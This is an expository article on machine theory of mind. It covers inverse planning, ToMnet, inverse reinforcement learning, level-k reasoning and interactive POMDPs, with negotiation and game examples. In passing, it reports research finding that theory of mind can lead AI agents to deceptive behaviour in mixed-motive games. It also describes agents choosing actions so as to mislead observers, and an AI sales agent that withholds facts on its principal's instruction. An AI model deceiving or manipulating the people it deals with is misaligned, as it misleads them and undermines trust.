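# Theory of mind in multi-agent AI: modelling what other agents want, say they want, and may be concealing

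## What it means for one agent to model another

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to another agent and use them to predict its behaviour. People rely on it all day. For example, when they see a woman searching through her purse, they suppose that she wants her phone and thinks it is in there (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). The term comes from research on chimpanzees, and child psychologists soon adopted it. AI researchers took it up because AI systems increasingly act among other agents, both human and artificial. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) pointed to groups of AI agents that already traded million-dollar assets, and expected personal assistants to represent their users in important tasks. Such an assistant will deal with others whose interests only partly match its user's and who may have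 reasons to misrepresent what they want.

### Agents, goals and types

An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Suppose a man is selling a used car. His goal is to get as much money as he can, but he would rather keep the car than take less than $6,000. That amount is his reservation value, the worst deal he would still accept. Goals can be written as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The seller's beliefs are what he takes to be true, with any degree of confidence, for example that the gearbox is sound or that there is a 30% chance of another buyer turning up this week. An intention is a course of action he has settled on, such as holding out until Friday. His policy is the rule he would use to choose an action in each situation he might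 face, including those that never arise. A policy can be random, like that of a poker player who bluffs one time in five.

Saying that a trading program "wants" a low price means that a utility function with that preference explains well what the program does. Such words do not imply that software has an inner life.

An agent's type is everything private about it that shapes its policy, above all its goals and beliefs. The idea goes back to Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. In one of his examples, two competing firms set prices without knowing each other's costs. Each firm's best price depends on its beliefs about the other's costs, its beliefs about what the other believes about its costs, and so on without end. To handle this, Harsanyi imagined a lottery before the game that draws each firm's costs and how much that firm knows about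 its rival. Both firms know the odds, but each sees only its own draw, which fixes its type. An agent can then assign probabilities to a stranger's possible types and revise them as it watches the stranger act.

### From chimpanzees to false beliefs

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind", which an individual has if it "imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because one can use a system of inferences about them to predict behaviour.

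Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that, for example, hung too high or lay outside his cage. After each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed the actor solving the problem. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this result could not establish why she chose as she did. She might have been completing a familiar sequence without considering the actor's mind, or picking what she would do herself in his place, which they called the empathy view.

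A further experiment gave evidence against empathy. Sarah saw the same problems with two actors, a trainer she liked and an acquaintance she disliked, and the choices now included mishaps such as falling over the box. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for the trainer, but only twice out of eight for the acquaintance. If she had merely put herself in the actor's place, she would have chosen the same way for both. But her choices still concerned what she wished for the two men, and did not show whether she understood what an actor *knew*. Premack and Woodruff tried to test this by showing her a child and an adult at the same tasks, but the result was inconclusive.

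The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the false-belief test for children in 1983. The standard version, the Sally–Anne story, is a simplification from 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. To answer correctly, as Leslie (2000) notes, the child must attribute to Sally both a desire for the marble and a belief about where it is. The belief has to be false because, if Sally were right, the child could predict where she would look from the marble's location alone, without thinking about Sally at all. Bloom and German (2000) explain that when the belief is false, a correct answer suggests the child understands that the mental state causes the action.

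Younger children consistently point to where the object really is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children typically switch to the right answer in the preschool years, and although the age varies somewhat from place to place, they develop along the same path everywhere. Apes understand what others want and whether others know something, but it remains doubtful whether they understand false beliefs.

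A child who understands that others can hold false beliefs may still fail the test, because it also requires following two characters and remembering two locations. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, cites an experiment in which three-year-olds did much better once the researchers removed the influence of the children's own knowledge. A correct answer from a language model proves little, because such stories are probably in its training data. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) raises this objection and replaces the story with a text game. The model is one of the players in a room where others come and go and objects move between containers, and the researchers judge it by its actions.

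### Prediction without theory of mind

Many accurate predictions need no theory of mind. If a commuter turns left at the same junction every morning for a month, anyone can predict tomorrow's turn by counting past ones. If the council then closes the left-hand road overnight, counting will still predict a left turn. That prediction will be right on the first morning, but only because the commuter hasn't heard about the closure, and it will be wrong on the second. An observer who attributes to the commuter a goal (reach the station) and a belief (the road is open) predicts both mornings correctly, because they expect the belief to change once the commuter finds the road closed. Premack and Woodruff made a similar distinction, attributing expectations in highly familiar situations to association and those in novel situations to a theory.

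*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its style of play or its goal. Building such models is often called opponent modelling, a term from early work on games like chess, though many researchers use "opponent" for partners too. The simplest method, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and counts the opponent's past actions. If the opponent has played left in 14 of 20 rounds, the model gives left a probability of 0.7 in the next. More elaborate versions make the count depend on what happened just before. None of these methods represents the opponent's preferences, so, as Albrecht and Stone observe, they are hard to extend to new situations. Other methods in their survey come closer to theory of mind. Some assume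 that the agent acts rationally and infer its utility function from its actions. Others keep a list of possible types and shift belief towards those that best predicted the agent's actions.

An agent's social behaviour is poor evidence of what kind of prediction it is making, or whether it is predicting at all. Gurney points to simulations in which very simple machines, with a few internal states and fixed rules for moving between them, evolve together until they coordinate and get into conflicts. He also describes an experiment in which people responded faster when a figure on the screen shared their perspective. Psychologists long interpreted this as automatic perspective-taking, but others later found the same effect when they replaced the figure with an arrow.

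Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested language models for the difference between playing well and tracking an opponent's beliefs. The models played a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two options, in which the seeker scores by matching the other player's choice and the hider by avoiding it. The opponents were programs with known rules, so the researchers could compare a model's report of an opponent's belief with the program's actual belief. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on past games improved its play in both roles against an opponent that models how others learn. Yet on six recorded matches, its belief reports were less accurate than a fixed guess of 50% (a mean squared error of 0.0161 against 0.0105). OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, also did worse than the fixed guess in a separate test on 24 matches, although its choices improved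 when the researchers gave it the correct belief. The samples are small, but they show that better play can come without better tracking of beliefs.

Part of the trouble is that researchers have meant different things by the term. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offers what he presents as the first rigorous definition for machines. It has two layers:

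- a learning process *f*, which assigns a model to each class of agents and changes with experience;
- the model *m* itself, which takes in the environment as the observer perceives it and returns "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, its likely next decision or its emotional state.

Taken alone, the formula would seem to cover even a program that predicts the next decision by counting past actions. Cuzzolin adds stricter requirements. He wants a machine to explain behaviour as well as forecast it, and he lists eight principles. Among them, the machine should start from a simulation of itself when it has no evidence about the other agent, and it should seek new evidence when several interpretations fit. It should also handle nested reasoning such as "I think that you think".

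### Partners, opponents and the cases in between

How far an agent can trust what another says depends on how their interests relate. In game theory, a game is any interaction in which each player's payoff (its result, measured in utility) depends on what the others do. In a fully cooperative game all players want the same outcomes, in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, and in a mixed-motive game their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Schelling (1980) chose the term "mixed-motive" because English has "partner" and "opponent" but no good word for the relation between two sides in a strike or a negotiation. He stressed that "mixed" describes the relationship between the players, each of whom may be clear about its own preferences.

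He illustrated the two extremes with a deck of cards. One player picks a card and the other tries to guess it. If both win on a correct guess, the first player should pick a card that the second is likely to think of. If the first player wins only when the guess is wrong, the first player should pick at random. If the players can talk, the first player in the cooperative version names the card, and the second has no reason to doubt it. In the zero-sum version, any remark that helped the second player would hurt the first, so the first has no reason to make one and the second has no reason to listen.

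The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game with mixed motives. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so defecting is better either way. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

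Suppose the two players can talk before they choose, and one persuades the other to cooperate by saying "I will cooperate." If the speaker means it, being believed raises its payoff from 0 to 3. If it plans to defect, being believed raises its payoff from 1 to 5. Both kinds of speaker have a reason to say it, and the one who plans to defect gains more, so the listener has reason to doubt it. The competition described in *MINDGAMES* (2026), in which 944 AI agents from 76 teams played against one another in four games, included a repeated three-player version of this game with messages before every choice.

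They can still be useful, because both players prefer 3 each to 1 each, and repetition makes that outcome achievable. If a partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, betraying it gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, so steady cooperation is at least as good whenever the chance of another round is one half or more. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating only loses points. The right choice therefore depends on the partner's type. A conditional cooperator wants its type to be known, and a defector wants to be mistaken for a conditional cooperator. Their messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't change the payoffs, and that they bind no one and cannot be checked when they are sent. Larger games have the same mixture of incentives. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), four players fight over territory on a map and negotiate with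 one another.

### What the other wants, says and conceals

Selling a car is a mixed-motive game too. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $6,000 and the buyer would pay as much as $7,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they disagree only about which price to choose.

The buyer has three things to work out. The first is what the seller wants, including his floor of $6,000, which she can only infer, perhaps from how quickly he lowers his price. The second is what he says he wants: "I need $7,500, and I'm in no hurry." She hears this directly, but he chose the words with her reaction in mind. The third is what he conceals, such as the fact that he is moving abroad on Sunday. He can conceal beliefs as well as goals, for instance by not mentioning a mechanic's warning about the gearbox. If his floor, his deadline and the state of the car were all common knowledge, she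 would have nothing to infer. Gurney makes a difference in information a precondition for theory of mind to be useful.

The buyer can trust the seller too much or too little. If she takes $7,500 at face value, she walks away from a deal worth $1,000 to the two of them together. If she ignores everything he says, she may offer $5,000 and lose the car to someone else. Alon (2026), in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, reports that theory of mind can lead to deceptive behaviour in such games, and that too much of it produces a "paranoid-like" over-reading of others. A buyer who sees a trick behind every mismatch between words and conduct is over-reading in this way, because what a seller wants, says and hides can differ even when he is not trying to make her believe something false.

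The seller may be unsure what price he would accept. Harsanyi allowed for players who lack full information about "even their own payoff functions". Someone who has never sold a car can say in good faith that he needs $7,500, then find that he is glad to take a firm offer of $6,200.

The seller may also change his plan. On Monday he promises to hold the car until Saturday, and means it. On Wednesday the job abroad falls through, and he keeps the car because he needs it himself. He has broken his commitment, but he reported his intention correctly on Monday. If the buyer concludes that he is a liar, she will misjudge his type and predict his behaviour badly the next time they deal.

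The speaker may also represent someone else, whose wants are the ones that matter. Suppose the seller has an AI agent handle the sale, and tells it to accept nothing under $6,800 and not to mention the move abroad. In economics, he is now the principal, the party on whose behalf an agent acts. The AI agent tells the buyer that it cannot go below $6,800. This accurately describes its instructions, but the seller would take $6,000. If he never told the agent that figure, the buyer cannot learn it by questioning the agent. She now has to infer both the agent's goals and the seller's, but she hears only from the agent.

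## Inferring goals from actions

Planning means starting with a goal and choosing actions to reach it, as when someone who wants coffee works out a route to the café. In inverse planning, an observer who sees only the route infers which goal would make it sensible. The method needs no messages from the other agent, so it is useful when there is reason to doubt what that agent says.

### Inverse planning step by step

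Suppose a museum visitor is heading either for the café (goal A) or for the exit (goal B), and a guard wants to know which. The calculation has three steps:

1. List the candidate goals and give each a prior probability, meaning its probability before any evidence. Here each gets 0.5.
2. For each goal, work out how likely a visitor with that goal would be to do what this visitor just did.
3. Multiply each prior by the matching likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it yields the posterior probability of each goal.

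The second step requires a model of how people choose. If the guard assumed that visitors always take the best step, a single wrong turn would rule out a goal for good. Researchers usually assume instead that better actions are more likely but never certain. The standard formula is the softmax rule:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of that action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

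The value of an action is how well it serves the goal, assuming the agent plans sensibly afterwards. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. With β = 0 it chooses at random, and with a very large β it almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose the visitor can step left or right, with these values:

| | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal A (café)** | 2 | 1 |
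| **Goal B (exit)** | 1 | 2 |

The visitor steps left. With β = 1, a visitor heading for the café steps left with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 0.73, and one heading for the exit does so with probability 0.27. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability of the café is also 0.73. After a second left step with the same values, this posterior rises to 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88. With β = 0, a visitor with either goal steps left with probability 0.5, so the guard learns nothing from the step.

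With β = 2, one step raises the probability to 0.88. How much the guard should conclude therefore depends on how competent the visitor is, and also on the prior. If only one visitor in ten goes to the café at this hour, the first left step with β = 1 raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.23.

The guard can then predict the next move by averaging over the goals. With equal priors and β = 1, the probability of another left step after the first is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.61.

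### Comparisons with human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this kind of calculation with people's inferences. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal and could not pass through walls. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was.

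In one comparison, people judged whether a dot was heading for goal A or goal B, which lay beyond a wall in the upper and lower corners. When the dot went round the end of a solid wall, they thought A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, the same movement made them rate B lower, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning gives the same result, since going round the wall is a poor route to B only if a shorter one exists.

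The rival models differed in what could count as a goal, so the studies also tested people's priors about goals. In the second experiment, people saw a whole path and judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

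| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the path | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row is a simple rule that uses only the latest move. It did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because, on most paths, the latest move points to the right answer. It went wrong where the latest moves fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier part of the path distinguished them.

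The third experiment shows why the choice of prior matters. Some dots detoured through the same square from several starting points. People concluded that such a dot meant to visit that square, and expected it to do so again. A model that lets goals change explains each detour as a change of goal, so it predicts further arbitrary changes. A model with one fixed goal can explain the detours only as mistakes.

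These correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, not accuracy about the goal. The researchers also chose β and the other settings to fit those judgments, although they checked the fit on held-out data. The agents, shown as dots, had no reason to hide where they were going.

The mazes were also simplified by letting the dots see everything. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed this simplification in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and turns back to the Korean one. People infer that he wanted Mexican food most and believed that a Mexican truck might be behind the building. No rule based on the nearest or latest target can produce this inference,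 because there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

The model reproduces this inference by testing combinations of desires and initial beliefs. For each combination, it calculates what the student would see on his way, how that would change his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to take each step, given the appeal of each truck and a small penalty for walking. Across 73 scenarios, its estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of desires and at 0.78 with their judgements of beliefs. For a version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, so leaving out false beliefs also made the inferences about desires worse. A rule based on motion cues matched the full model on beliefs (0.77) but did worse on desires (0.62), even with ten separately fitted weights.

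In a second experiment, people could not see the food carts and had to infer the carts' locations from the path of someone who could. The full model again correlated at 0.91 with their answers, while none of the alternatives got above 0.63. Watching a better-informed agent can reveal facts about the world as well as about the agent.

### ToMnet

In these models the researchers write down the possible goals and the choice rule by hand. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn both from watching many agents. It has three parts:

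- a character net, which compresses the agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers;
- a mental state net, which does the same for the current episode so far;
- a prediction net, which combines the two with the current situation and predicts what the agent will do next.

The agents moved around 11-by-11 grids containing four objects. Each agent had its own preferences among the objects and received a small penalty for every step. Given one of an agent's past episodes, ToMnet could predict the agent's next step in a new grid and which object it would end up taking. The network had no access to the agents' reward functions and did not have to infer them explicitly.

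In one version of the experiment, a fifth of the agents received a much larger penalty for each step, so they generally took whatever was nearest. ToMnet learned to distinguish a strong preference for an object from a tendency to avoid extra steps. If an agent had gone out of its way for an orange object, the network predicted that the agent would do so again from anywhere in a new grid. If an agent had taken the closest object, the network mostly predicted that the agent would take a nearby one next time. Inverse planning uses the same reasoning, treating an action as stronger evidence of a preference when it takes more effort.

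Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a grid version of the Sally–Anne test. Objects sometimes swapped places while the agent was away at another square, and the agent could not always see the swap. ToMnet passed the test by learning to predict that the agent would act on what it had seen, even when ToMnet's own input showed a swap that the agent had missed.

The network learns what to expect of a population, which is both a strength and a weakness. Its predictions got worse when the researchers trained it on one species of agent and tested it on another. The agents it observed also acted alone, so none of them had to anticipate other agents.

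### Language models and Bayesian inference

Cuzzolin still calls Bayesian theory of mind the mainstream approach to handling uncertainty about other minds. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, applies the softmax rule to the estimated cost of the best plan from wherever the agent believes it is, then infers goals and beliefs together. The approach is hard to scale from a grid, which has few possible goals, to a kitchen or a business negotiation, which has no obvious list of them. Calculating the value of every action under every combination of goal and belief quickly becomes impractical.

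Several methods use language models to fill these gaps. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model proposes a small set of possible goals, beliefs or observations, and the method discards those that do not fit. The language model then estimates probabilities, such as how likely a person with a given belief and goal is to open a particular cupboard, and the method combines these using Bayes' rule. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also gets the likelihood of each action from a language model. It adds up the log-likelihoods over a sequence of actions and selects the hypothesis with the highest total.

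*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to generate hypotheses about what an agent prefers, consider what the agent would probably do under each, and update its beliefs after seeing what the agent does. The researchers compared this procedure with simpler prompts and with an exact Bayesian calculation, giving every version the same hypotheses so that any differences in their results came from the reasoning.

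Bayes' rule cannot correct bad inputs. If the language model omits the true goal from the candidates, no amount of evidence will add it, and the probability will go to whichever wrong goal best fits the observed actions. If the model overestimates how sensible an action is under some goal, that error is repeated at every step.

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) continues ToMnet's approach and has no explicit list of goals. The researchers had two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, act together. One copy, the partner, wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers reduced its internal activity during that reasoning to ten vectors (lists of numbers). They trained the other copy to produce matching vectors from its own viewpoint, without seeing the partner's reasoning. In later games, the trained agent generates ten vectors of this kind before it reasons and acts. The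 idea is that vectors can keep several possibilities open, whereas a sentence such as "my partner is fetching a plate" tends to commit the agent to one.

The training raised the average score in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, from 94.7 to 106.7. Training the model to describe the partner's reasoning in words raised it only to 97.6. An agent that received the partner's actual next action and intention scored 117.7, so the training missed much of the possible gain. In a mixed-motive negotiation among several parties, the share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, though prompting the untrained model to think about the other parties gave 68%. The gains in Overcooked held with a partner running on GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that was not used in the training. The vectors also helped the agent answer direct questions about a partner's beliefs, desires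 and next actions, which is evidence that they carry information about the partner as well as the task.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

An observer often wants more than the most likely goal from a list. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer looks for a whole reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every action in every situation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as inferring one that explains an expert's demonstrations.

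In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because then no action is better than any other. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but this function is not guaranteed to be the agent's real one.

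Assuming that the agent's choices are somewhat noisy removes part of the problem. Under the softmax rule with a known, positive β, an agent with zero reward would choose at random, so any regular pattern in its choices is evidence against zero reward. Suppose the museum visitor turns left 73% of the time at a certain junction. The softmax rule implies that left is worth more than right by ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β, or about 1/β.

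But the guard doesn't know β. If it is 2, the same 73% implies a difference of only 0.5. If it is −1, the difference is −1, which means the visitor prefers the right-hand path but tends to pick the option he likes less. All three explanations predict the same behaviour at this junction, so the guard couldn't tell them apart however long he watched the visitor there.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general argument. They use the word "planner" for whatever converts an agent's reward function into its policy, including all its biases and limitations. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

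1. An agent's policy depends on its reward function and its planner, and an observer can see neither.
2. The most that an observer can learn by watching is the policy itself, meaning what the agent would do in every situation.
3. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores rewards and always produces the policy will do.
4. Therefore the policy alone does not rule out any reward function.

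The obvious objection is that a planner that ignores rewards is absurd, and that a sensible observer would prefer simpler explanations. Scientists do this all the time when several theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that simplicity favours the wrong candidates. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

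- the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always produces the observed policy;
- the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward;
- the same reward has its sign reversed, and the planner takes the lowest.

A realistic account of a person, including their preferences, forgetfulness and procrastination, needs a longer program. Even if an observer finds such an account, reversing the signs of both its reward and its planner produces another of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

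This part of the argument is less secure than the first because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some contrived languages the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely. Even so, something about how the agent reasons has to come from outside the observations.

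The softmax rule is one such assumption, and it can fail in ordinary cases. It treats mistakes as random, so they should cancel out over time, but many human mistakes are systematic. For example, a visitor who wants to reach the exit might misread the same sign every time and turn left. Each left turn then raises the calculated probability that he wants the café, which exceeds 0.9999 after ten turns with β = 1.

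### When other players are involved

The value of an action in a game depends on what the other players do, so an observer has to know what the agent expected of them. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, is equally likely to be selfish or a conditional cooperator. A selfish player values outcomes at these payoffs, while a conditional cooperator dislikes exploiting a partner and values that outcome at 2 instead of 5. The observer sees one defection and uses the softmax rule with β = 1.

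| Player's estimate that the other will cooperate | Chance that a selfish player defects | Chance that a conditional cooperator defects | Posterior probability that the player is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

A player's defection is fairly good evidence of selfishness if the player was confident that the other player would cooperate, but it is hardly evidence if the player expected to be betrayed, since a conditional cooperator would probably have done the same. An observer who misjudges the player's expectations will therefore misjudge the player's goals too.

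Inverse reinforcement learning with several agents must handle this for every player at once. One way is to assume an equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best response to what the others actually do. The observer can then infer each player's expectations from the others' behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for people who have played together for a long time, but strangers often misjudge each other. Another way is to estimate each player's expectations based on what that player has seen so far, for instance by counting the others' past moves.

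Both approaches become harder if beliefs are nested, meaning that the players reason about one another's reasoning. The student in the food-truck study does not think about the person watching him, but a player in a mixed-motive game may know that others draw conclusions from each move and choose moves that mislead them.

### Ways round the ambiguity

People regularly infer one another's goals despite this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions that could not have come from observation. Engineers can build such assumptions into a model as priors, for example, that agents usually avoid needless effort and rarely want the opposite of what they pursue. But these priors come from experience with people, and an AI agent may make quite different mistakes. ToMnet predicted the behaviour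 of unfamiliar species of agent less accurately because its prior did not suit them.

Observing an agent in varied situations also helps. A single detour could be a mistake, but the dots in the third maze experiment made the same detour from several starting points, which was hard to explain by chance. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show a similar benefit for agents whose choices include a known degree of randomness, as under the softmax rule. Watching such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. If the observer doesn't know how the agent chooses, Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains, however many environments the observer sees.

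An observer can create informative situations instead of waiting for them. If the café and the exit lie in almost the same direction from a junction, a visitor's choice there gives little evidence of where they are going. At a junction where the values differ by 3 instead of 1, a single step towards the café would raise its probability to 0.95. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can cooperate for several rounds until the partner has good reason to expect more cooperation. A defection after that is closer to the first row of the table than to the second, so it reveals more about the partner's goals. However, each round of cooperating with a defector yields 0 instead of 1. The test also works less well on a partner who recognises it and behaves well until it is over.

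The remaining option is to predict behaviour without deciding what the goal is. Every pair of planner and reward function that fits a policy makes the same predictions about that policy, so prediction alone does not require choosing between them. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, apply a practical version of this approach to playing Overcooked with unfamiliar partners. They create a varied pool of simulated partners, group those that play well with one another's teammates, and train a specialist policy for each group. A separate network estimates the new partner's immediate intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist for the group that the partner most resembles. This agent did better than a single policy trained for the whole pool, and its advantage grew with the size of the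 pool.

Intentions of this kind are easy to check because the game supplies the correct labels during training. Overcooked is also fully cooperative, so the partner's ultimate goal is never in doubt. In a negotiation, the other side's goal is uncertain. For example, two sellers may both have refused every offer so far, but if one wants more money and the other wants a later handover, they will respond differently to a new offer that changes only the date.

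## Reasoning about an agent that reasons back

Inverse planning treats another agent's actions as evidence of its goals. An agent that knows it is being observed can choose its actions partly to influence what the observer concludes. The observer then has to work out what the agent expected it to conclude, and the agent may have anticipated that too. How many of these steps it is worth reasoning through depends on how many the other agent reasons through.

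### Rock-paper-scissors and level-k models

Suppose Anne and Sally play rock-paper-scissors many times, and Sally has lately played a lot of paper. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, use this example to show how the layers of reasoning build up:

- At depth 0, Sally plays paper again without thinking about Anne.
- At depth 1, Anne expects paper, so she plays scissors.
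- At depth 2, Sally expects Anne to reason this way, so she plays rock.

At depth 3, Anne would expect rock and play paper, and the cycle would start again.

Each depth beats the one just below it, but greater depth isn't always better. At depth 2, Sally plays rock, which would lose to a player who repeats paper out of habit. The best depth is exactly one more than the opponent's, so a player needs to estimate how deeply the opponent reasons. One move is poor evidence of that depth, because depth 0 and depth 3 both lead to paper.

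Game theory's solution is to pick each option at random a third of the time, so that nobody can outguess the player. But people are bad at producing random sequences, and a player who chooses randomly can't exploit an opponent's habits.

Economists describe this kind of reasoning with level-k models. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, and a level-k player chooses the best response to level k−1. Consider a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is about 50, so a level-1 player names 33 and a level-2 player names 22. A player who continues this reasoning indefinitely reaches 0, and loses if the others stopped after one or two steps. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the next one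 down.

When people reason about each other's reasoning, they usually stop after very few steps. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, cite one estimate of 1.5 steps on average in one-off games, and another closer to 0.5.

People do better with practice against the same opponent. Buergi and colleagues studied 553 people in repeated games like rock-paper-scissors. Some played against programs that reasoned at depth 0, 1 or 2 and kept to one depth for 40 rounds at a time. The players did not know when the depth changed, yet about 80% adapted successfully to all three, although they scored less against deeper programs. A model in which players keep revising their beliefs about the opponent's depth explained their choices better than models of simple learning from rewards or past moves. A modeller can therefore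 treat depth as part of an agent's type and infer it from the agent's behaviour, along with its goals.

### Interactive POMDPs

Rock-paper-scissors has no hidden facts and no lasting consequences. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) develops a general method for situations that have both. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, revises the probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time.

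Their example is a game with two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1, and the player hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door after a single growl has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. After two growls from the same side, the player is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door has an expected value of about 6.7.

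In a two-player version, the game places the tiger at random again whenever either player opens a door, so earlier growls are no longer evidence of where it is. The players can hear each other's doors creak, but imperfectly. Opening a door produces the right creak 90% of the time, and a player who is listening produces a false creak from each side 5% of the time. Say the first player expects the other either to open the left door or to listen, and then hears the left door creak. If she had put the chance of his opening it at 5%, she should now put it at 49%, and if she had put it at 50%, she should now put it at 95%.

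Her starting estimate should depend on what he has heard, because a player should wait after one growl and act after two. She therefore has to track his beliefs about the tiger in order to track the tiger itself.

In an interactive POMDP, each state therefore combines the physical world with a model of the other agent. The most detailed kind of model is a type, which includes the other agent's beliefs, its preferences and what it is able to observe. After each round, the observer updates its beliefs as follows:

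new belief in (s′, θ′) ∝ sum over all (s, θ) and a of: old belief in (s, θ) × P(a | θ) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(o | s′, a) × P(θ′ | θ, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, θ is the other agent's type, a is the other agent's action and o is what the observer perceives. The primes mark new values, and the sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula leaves out the observer's own action, which it knows. The four probabilities stand for four steps:

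1. P(a | θ) is how likely an agent of that type was to take that action, as in ordinary inverse planning.
2. P(s′ | s, a) is how likely the action was to change the world in that way.
3. P(o | s′, a) is how likely the observer was to perceive what it did if this happened.
4. P(θ′ | θ, a, s′) is how likely the other agent was to see something that would change its own beliefs from those in θ to those in θ′.

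The fourth step makes the method interactive. To calculate it, the observer has to run the other agent's belief update inside its own. If the other agent is also modelling the observer, that update contains another, and so on without end.

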